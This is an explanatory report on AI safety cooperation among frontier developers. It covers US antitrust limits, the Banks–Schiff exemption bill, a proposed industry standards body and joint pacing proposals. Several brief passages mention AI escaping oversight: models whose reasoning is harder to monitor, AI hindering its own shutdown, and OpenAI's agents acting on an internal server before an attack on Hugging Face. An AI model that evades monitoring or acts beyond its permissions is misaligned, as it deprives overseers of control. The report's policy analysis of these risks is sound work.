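Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers. This can make the model more capable but also harder to monitor. A developer that gave up the technique for safety after a poor score could fall behind one that used it, so keeping reasoning readable may eventually require an agreement between the companies, not only between their researchers.

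## Competition law and the proposed exemption for safety

Any AI developer is free to decide on its own to avoid designs that make a model's reasoning unreadable. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another to avoid them, they might break US competition (antitrust) law, because rivals would be agreeing to give up a technique that could improve their products. Most cooperation beyond exchanging warnings raises the same legal problem.

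### How courts judge agreements between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever their purpose or effect. If two bakeries agree on the price of bread, a court needs only proof that they agreed, and won't ask whether the price was fair or why they wanted it. Agreements between competitors to divide up customers or limit how much they produce usually fall under this rule too.

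Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. They look at the particular market and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, such as a better or cheaper product.

Even then, safety is a difficult argument to make. In the 1970s the US government sued an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because the Sherman Act doesn't let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* likewise concludes that public safety justifications "do not fare well" under the rule of reason. People at the Law Reform Institute wrote the article. The institute advised the sponsors of a bill to change the law, which gives them a reason to stress the risk, but the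 engineers' case supports their conclusion.

Companies also have more to fear than the government. Customers and competitors harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

### The existing protection for threat information

Cybersecurity firms had this problem before AI developers did. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, found that some companies were reluctant to tell competitors about cyber threats because their lawyers had advised against it. That April, the two agencies jointly stated that antitrust law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing.

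The statement covers technical information, such as the traces an attack leaves and the measures that stop it, but not prices, costs, customers, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement therefore doesn't settle whether AI developers may coordinate the pace of their work or the timing of releases. The statement also gives only two federal agencies' view of the law, and it can't stop a private lawsuit or a case under state law.

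Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials). Under the act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the act may have changed little about what was legal but made companies far more certain of it.

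At the start of December 2026, the act was in force under a stopgap spending bill that extended it until the 11th. Congress originally enacted it for ten years. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then restored it until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). After a second brief lapse, a law of 3 February renewed it retroactively until the end of September, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

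Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns. Industry groups warned Congress in July that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the act's protections. A company setting up a permanent channel with its rivals can hardly rely on a law that may lapse every few months.

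Congress also wrote the act for ordinary attacks on computer systems, so it clearly covers a hacker's internet address. It less clearly covers information about a Chinese lab that pays for accounts under false names and copies a model's answers, and it hardly covers information about a model that learns to hide its plans from its own developer.

### How much the law holds developers back

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress in June 2026 that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Reports in April had described a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against model copying. The three companies may have exchanged signs of copying, but by Meserole's account they had no joint plan for stopping it.

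Just Security also reports that, in off-the-record discussions, employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak may need a legal review before calling a colleague at another firm, and may decide that the call isn't worth the trouble. The lawyers have had less official guidance since late 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

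It is hard to know how much of this caution is really about the law, because companies that don't want to help a rival can say that their lawyers won't allow it, and nobody outside can check. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued for an exemption on these grounds, saying that companies would then "lose the excuse for staying silent".

### Three acts under these rules

Suppose Anthropic finds criminals using Claude to break into hospitals, and sends OpenAI the criminals' email addresses, payment details and methods. This is safe under competition law, since both the 2014 statement and the 2015 act were meant for such cases. Anthropic should leave out commercial details, such as what its other customers pay, and OpenAI should decide for itself whether to close the criminals' accounts. If the two companies agreed not to serve a particular customer, that customer could accuse them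 of an illegal boycott. The main risk of a lawsuit would come from legitimate customers, such as a start-up that both companies wrongly suspected of distillation.

It is arguable whether competition law allows developers to agree on a common safety test. Suppose five developers all run the same test of whether their models can help someone make a dangerous virus, and publish the scores. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and allow this, because customers get better information and no company has to change what it sells. The legal risk is greater if the developers agree not to sell any model until it passes. They would then be deciding together which models can be sold, and if the test cost millions of dollars to run, it could shut out small firms.

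Mondaq advises companies to define such projects narrowly, keep commercially sensitive information out of them, check whether they exclude anyone, and let each company make its own decisions. This is sound legal advice, but the last part weakens the test because a careless developer can still release a model that fails it.

Developers who agree to delay training runs risk violating antitrust law. Suppose three developers promise not to start training larger models for six months while they work out how to monitor them. A court could treat this as competitors agreeing to limit output and find it illegal per se. The developers could reply that a training run isn't a product and that the rule of reason should apply, but their main justification would still be safety, which the Supreme Court rejected as a defense in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). OpenAI's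 two-week pause in 2026 didn't carry this risk because OpenAI acted alone, but it would have if OpenAI had first got Anthropic to promise to pause too.

Competition law may even hinder something the government wants. Suppose several companies were willing to let officials examine a new model for 60 days, twice as long as the June executive order provides for. A company that did so alone could fall a month behind its rivals, but if they all agreed to do it, they would be jointly delaying their products. Just Security expects antitrust fears to prevent such an agreement, though the public might benefit from it. The government could avoid the problem by requiring the longer review, because obeying the same law isn't an agreement between companies.

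### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law. Bob Latta and George Whitesides led it in the House. The text, Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, covers six risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a company that one of them controls, steals, distills or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
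- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes its operators to lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
- AI makes it much harder for the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
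- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The exemption would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks in good faith. The fourth risk would probably cover what OpenAI's agents did to its internal server before the attack on Hugging Face. With the exemption in place, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a clear answer on antitrust, whatever the company's actual reasons for not warning other developers.

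The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI if the agreement's sole purpose is to reduce one of the six risks. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, describing the risk and the planned restriction. So the bill would protect all three acts above, including the delayed training run, if the companies met its conditions.

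The bill would allow more than its publicity suggests. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), the sponsors mostly discuss distillation and foreign threats. Their summary mentions delaying the deployment of high-risk models but omits that rivals could also agree to limit development and training. A lawmaker who supported the bill as a measure against Chinese copying would also be voting to let American companies agree to slow down.

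### What would keep companies honest

A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk. Any other purpose could play only an insubstantial part. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement would probably increase the covered risks overall.

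Companies that jointly delayed a large training run could find it difficult to prove that safety was their only purpose, because the delay would also save them money, at least for a while. They would need records showing that they delayed because of a specific danger, not to save money. Even with such records, a cautious lawyer might advise a company against an agreement that it could have to defend at trial.

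The safeguards also have gaps. Companies must notify the Justice Department before they act, but they don't have to get its approval or wait for a reply. Three developers could send the notice and begin a six-month delay the same day. The bill also exempts the notice from freedom of information requests and doesn't require anyone to publish it later. Customers might therefore never learn that the companies had agreed to hold back better products, though some secrecy makes sense when a notice describes an unfixed weakness.

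Schiff's office lists price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that "stays illegal" in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). But the bill's clause ruling these out applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. For joint delays and limits, the exclusive-purpose test has to rule out the same conduct. If one company agreed not to release models for biology and its rival agreed not to release models for hacking, they might call the agreement risk reduction, but it would also divide up a market.

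An earlier version would have given enforcers more power. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) proposed a similar exemption in June as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have ended a company's protection by determining that the company was acting in bad faith. The July bill leaves the FTC out of both provisions and requires the Justice Department to argue its case before a judge. Companies would find that more predictable, but there would be less government oversight of them.

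An American exemption also wouldn't protect these companies abroad. European authorities apply their own competition rules to companies that sell in Europe, as all the leading American developers do.

### The dispute over a waiver

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has called for slower development, wants a narrow waiver so that competing developers can coordinate on safety without risking accusations of collusion. Chris Lehane of OpenAI says companies don't need one. The safety work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic that he described in September began without an exemption, so some joint work is evidently possible under current law. Google endorsed the Banks–Schiff bill and is the only frontier developer on the sponsors' list of supporters.

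Antitrust officials from both parties mostly agree with Lehane. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the existing rules can accommodate safety work and has offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, says legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argues that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products.

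Kanter is probably right about threat information, jailbreaks and most joint testing. His argument is much weaker for an agreement to delay training, which the law may well prohibit. Amodei and Lehane may therefore disagree less about the law than about what they want to do under it. Companies can compare safeguards with their rivals under current law, but to slow down together they need Congress to change the law or the government to impose the slowdown.

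AI companies have sought that too. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". According to PYMNTS, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption could strengthen the largest developers.

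He is more suspicious of the combination than of the exemption alone. If three leaders voluntarily stopped training for six months and nobody else did, smaller rivals would have six months to catch up. If the leaders could also get the government to impose their jointly written rules on everyone, they would gain protection from competition. Customers could lose in either case, because the best models would improve more slowly while the companies kept charging for the old ones.

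According to Mondaq, the Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. Guidance would be a sensible first step for information sharing, because it needs no vote in Congress and would answer most of the questions that keep researchers from calling one another. But companies would still face private lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw the guidance, as the agencies did with the 2000 guidelines. Guidance would also be a weak basis for joint delays, because it can't make an illegal agreement legal.

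### The exemption in Congress

The exemption had not become law by the start of December 2026. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier that year, before negotiations. It is unclear whether the exemption was still in the bill by December.

The defence bill was also stuck. According to Riley, in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, the House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to start debating its own version, when Democrats objected to the bill's funding level and to military action against Iran. The House version would also extend the 2015 act until 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35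 business associations urged Congress in November to keep that provision. Both the old protection and the proposed one thus depended partly on a dispute over defence spending.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. The exemption has a reasonable chance of returning because it has supporters in both parties.

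Two House cosponsors of the proposed exemption, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also wrote the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This would make some cooperation unnecessary, because rivals wouldn't have to negotiate over whether to do these things and none could gain an advantage by refusing. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

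Neither bill was close to passing. In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election. Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act in November so that it would not override stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Until Congress acts, developers that want common safety rules will have to write them to comply with existing antitrust law.

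## The plan for a shared standards body

Since July 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a body to write common safety rules. That month Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. By September the three companies were reportedly planning to go ahead without government oversight.

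### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the body to set a threshold on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reaches it would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not people could download it. The developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure how much it could help with hacking or biological attacks, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

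Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

The industry would provide most of the money, since the body would need a lot of computing power and would compete with AI companies for staff. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the board would have a majority of independent members, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

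The companies had a practical reason to want a shared standards body, since a written standard would at least give developers something to prepare for. The June executive order gave officials no veto over new models, but that same month the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved.

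The idea quickly won support. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, however, that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one for aviation, with the power to block model releases from its first day. Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The private standards body that Amodei joined talks about was much weaker than the agency he had asked for.

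### What FINRA can do

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for insider trading and manipulation, and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

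Suppose a broker repeatedly trades shares in a client's account just to earn commissions. FINRA can demand records from the broker's firm, fine it, and in a serious case expel it. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm loses that business. The firm can appeal to the SEC.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The body reported in September |
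|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Yes, and the SEC approves most of them | Yes, under federal oversight | Yes, without government oversight |
| Examining members | Yes, and it can demand records | It tests models before release | It may test models, but this is undecided |
| Membership | Required by law for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary, later a condition of release in the US | Terms undecided, but no legal duty to join |
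| Punishment | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Later, no US release for a model that fails | None published |

An AI developer expelled from a purely private body could keep selling its models. The members could sign a contract that includes fines, but a company that disliked the terms would not sign. Large customers such as banks and hospitals could give the rules some force by buying only models that met the standard, since leaving the body would then cost a developer money.

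A contract could also secure outside evaluators' access to the models. At present each company decides what they see, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose that developers promise money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include unreleased internal models, which matters because the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was one. Vinh Nguyen has worked on AI for the government at the NSA, and Elham Tabassi at NIST.

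Even with a federal agency behind it, FINRA has a mixed record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year, although at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that sue over securities, so it has some interest in finding fault, but the count of zero doesn't depend on its judgement.

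Nguyen and colleagues see a closer parallel in the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. The public lost trust in the agencies in the financial crisis of 2008. FINRA addresses this kind of conflict of interest by having more public members than industry members on its board, but public members can acquire conflicts too.

### Why the government's version stalled

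Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it and that the SEC would have overseen the new body. The SEC was the obvious choice because, as Kahn notes, it is the only federal agency that the law explicitly allows to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations.

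The plan did not get much further. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In a Chinese article, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both articles summarise the same report by The Information. Their explanations are compatible, since officials may have withdrawn their support because two powerful executives objected, but that link rests on unnamed sources.

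According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should make sure its own products are safe. Huang attacked the premise for such coordination at a conference on 14 September, saying that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science" and calling such predictions irresponsible.

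Both companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord two weeks later, promising to hire external auditors. Zuckerberg and Huang evidently accept auditors that each company chooses for itself. They seem warier of a shared authority in which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot of influence, because Meta competes with those companies and Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry.

According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Congress was also moving slowly before the November elections. That left the three companies to either build something private or wait.

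### What the companies have confirmed

On 13 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks, citing people familiar with them. OpenAI confirmed two days later that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the discussions had been going on since July.

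Chris Lehane of OpenAI had already written that month that the company would help build a voluntary effort "with or without government support". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* also quotes him as saying that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents, but this proposal was about national and international standards in general.

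Nearly everything else comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which it published on 24 September, is the source for the launch date of late 2026 or early 2027, the lack of government oversight and the provisional name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Many outlets repeated these details, which makes them look better established than they are. Stan says her publication had not verified them.

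By early December there was no public sign that the body had launched. None of the three companies was known to have announced a founding date, a leader or a set of rules. The plan wasn't clearly late, because Hassabis had hoped in July that a body would be operating before the end of the year, and the reported target allows for a start in early 2027.

Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly agreed to develop and follow common technical standards by signing the Paris call in November, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. Google did not sign, although the idea for the standards body came from one of its executives.

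### The reported functions

李 lists four tasks that the working group has in mind for SAFA:

- **Supporting outside tests before release.** The body would help independent evaluators test new models. It could, for example, have every company give evaluators the same amount of time and the same access, so that a developer in a hurry couldn't offer three days when its rivals offered thirty.
- **Setting rules for reporting incidents.** A shared deadline would have let everyone see whether OpenAI took too long to tell the Australian government about Medicare.
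- **Making old promises checkable.** Developers have made many voluntary commitments in loose language. "We monitor our models during testing" could become a rule that someone must stop a test within an hour if an agent reaches the internet. An outsider can check that rule against a log.
- **Accrediting auditors.** The body would decide which organisations and people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, much as accountants need a licence before they can audit a bank.

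Accreditation may be the most useful of these, because the Accord's signatories are already supposed to hire external auditors and nobody has said what would qualify an auditor. But the companies agreed to hire them by 31 December, according to Reuters, so the first auditors will probably start work before SAFA could accredit anyone. They also need minimum internal standards by the end of January. If SAFA existed by then, it could supply a single set for its members, but Meta and Nvidia would still have to agree to use it.

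The working group was also considering who should lead the body. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, about becoming chief executive, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李 also lists the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg as candidates, but says that nobody had formally approached some of the people on the list. A body led by people from both parties would have a better chance of surviving a change of government.

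The names suggested for scientific adviser show how few people in this field have no ties. Beth Barnes founded METR, which might well want SAFA's accreditation as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know a great deal about testing models, but either would have to stay out of some decisions.

### Would it test models itself?

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests or leave them to others. CAISI already tests models for the US government, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources for the increasingly complex tests that new models need. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests, but how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work was still undecided.

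There are reasons to doubt CAISI. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Hyperdimensional cites reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the release of Mythos and could not even talk to other agencies. An industry body that pays industry salaries could hire faster and would be less exposed to quarrels within the government.

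CAISI can test in classified settings, which a private body can't do on its own. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA has never had to handle findings that were themselves a matter of national security. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. They recommend setting up a small group with security clearances, and writing rules for what to classify, before testing produces its first dangerous result.

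A sensible division would leave tests on weapons and advanced hacking to CAISI and give SAFA the tests that don't require secret information, such as whether a model deceives its users or ignores its instructions. The two bodies would still need to settle which result counts when they disagree, because otherwise a developer could publish the one it preferred.

Other organisations are working on the same problem. In June, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backed Appia, a project meant to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI's policy blueprint, published around the same time, called for a stronger CAISI. In a few months, OpenAI has supported three institutions with overlapping tasks, and it hasn't publicly explained which would do what.

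Testers also lack a settled method. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models soon reach the top score on any benchmark, that published results often leave out their uncertainty, and that a certificate gives little information about a system that its developer keeps changing. They would rather certify how a company monitors its models than certify a model at a single point in time. This approach would suit a body with no power to delay a release, because good monitoring also matters after the release.

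### Who counts as a frontier developer?

SAFA would choose the benchmarks that determine which models it covers. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold.

This would leave out some models that are close to the best. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost matched the leading American models, according to Kahn. A threshold that applied equally to everyone might well cover K3. But Moonshot has little reason to give its next model to a body founded by companies that accuse it of copying theirs, and a private body can't force it to.

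Under Hassabis's original plan, the US government could have kept a foreign model off the American market until it passed. This would have worked better for models people use through a company's website than for models they can download, because downloaded copies spread quickly. Kahn adds that no rule about the US market would stop another country from building a dangerous model for its own military.

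### Who would write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with all three companies, so Gomez isn't a neutral judge. But his company signed the Paris call two months later, which suggests he objects more to who writes the rules than to having them.

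The rules could favour the founders without anyone intending it. Suppose SAFA required every frontier developer to have staff watching its agents day and night. Google could easily afford this, while a company that had just reached the threshold with a hundred employees might have to postpone its launch. Or suppose SAFA required developers, as a basic precaution, to be able to shut down every copy of a model. No developer of a downloadable model could comply. 李 reports that people in the industry fear such barriers, especially for open models.

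Hassabis tried to meet this objection in advance. He would give open-source representatives seats on the board, exempt all models below the threshold, including those from start-ups and universities, and give any organisation that reached the threshold the same status as Google. The exemption protects most small companies, but not the few that are about to catch up with the leaders, which are the competitors the leaders have most reason to fear.

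Hassabis also made these promises for a body under federal oversight, and it is not publicly known whether SAFA would keep the independent majority or the open-source seats. A small brokerage that thinks a FINRA rule is unfair can object to the SEC before the rule takes effect. Gomez would have no comparable authority to appeal to, except perhaps a court under competition law.

There is a serious case for keeping the government out. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The administration had already frozen Anthropic's models without any published standard, and a company has reason to fear an agency that could do this routinely. But a standards body could be independent of the White House without depending on Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

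Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to avoid both. They would separate writing standards from testing, and let the industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for the standards. Organisations with a record of serving the public would run the tests, and allied governments and public interest groups would have seats. This is a better design than either Hassabis's or the one reported in September. Its weakness is that they don't say who would pay for the standards if the industry may not.

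Other critics doubt that companies will accept rules that hurt them. The L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the industry welcomes regulation as long as it designs the rules. But Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and Amodei has asked for an agency that could stop his own company's products. Companies risk little by asking for regulation while Congress is unlikely to act, so the details of SAFA's rules will be better evidence of what they will accept.

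According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry, whether or not it solves anything. The Forum has the same three companies among its members and has been working towards common tests and danger thresholds. SAFA would add something only if it could say publicly that a member had broken a rule, which the Forum is not known to have done.

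Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but he wanted a clear plan for making it mandatory and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis's proposal had the beginnings of such a plan, since the government would have made passing the tests a condition of release once the tests worked. The three companies can't impose that condition themselves, but they could publish in SAFA's founding documents which rules they want Congress to make binding, and by when.

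## Proposals to slow development together

Demis Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if AI became more dangerous. Other people in the industry made slowing down, or pacing, their main proposal in 2026. By early December several developers had paused some of their own work or let outsiders inspect more of it, but no two had announced a joint limit.

### What the insiders asked for

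On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked Washington for a way to slow AI and had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web. The total soon passed 1,300. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

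The signatories were worried about AI that automates AI research, since each generation of models could then speed up work on the next. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace development across the whole frontier (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). They didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, so a chief executive could sign without delaying any project.

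Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: developers give embedded evaluators employee-like access, then coordinate their pace with one another, and governments cooperate globally. TechCrunch, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), said he wanted common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. Starting with evaluators makes sense because a company has little reason to accept a limit if it can't check whether its rivals are keeping to it.

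Pachocki had argued in his own essay six days earlier that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. On the day the essay was published, the company reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked.

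His second essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November), contains the most specific proposal so far. Developers would agree on a limit and not build models beyond it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Altman endorsed the idea. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki set no first limit or starting date. He also didn't say who would verify that companies complied.

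### What Pachocki would measure

Before a language model produces each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well those predictions match a text the model wasn't trained on, and lower is better. For example, if the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the natural logarithms of those probabilities, without their minus signs, are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

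OpenAI measures its models' log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully step by step. Models below 0.8 became very good at hacking and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes.

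Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would account for better training methods, which let a company build a stronger model with the same chips. Pachocki thinks AI could help discover many such methods as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

However, perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed reasoning models, the biggest advance of that period. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other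 measurements but hasn't specified them.

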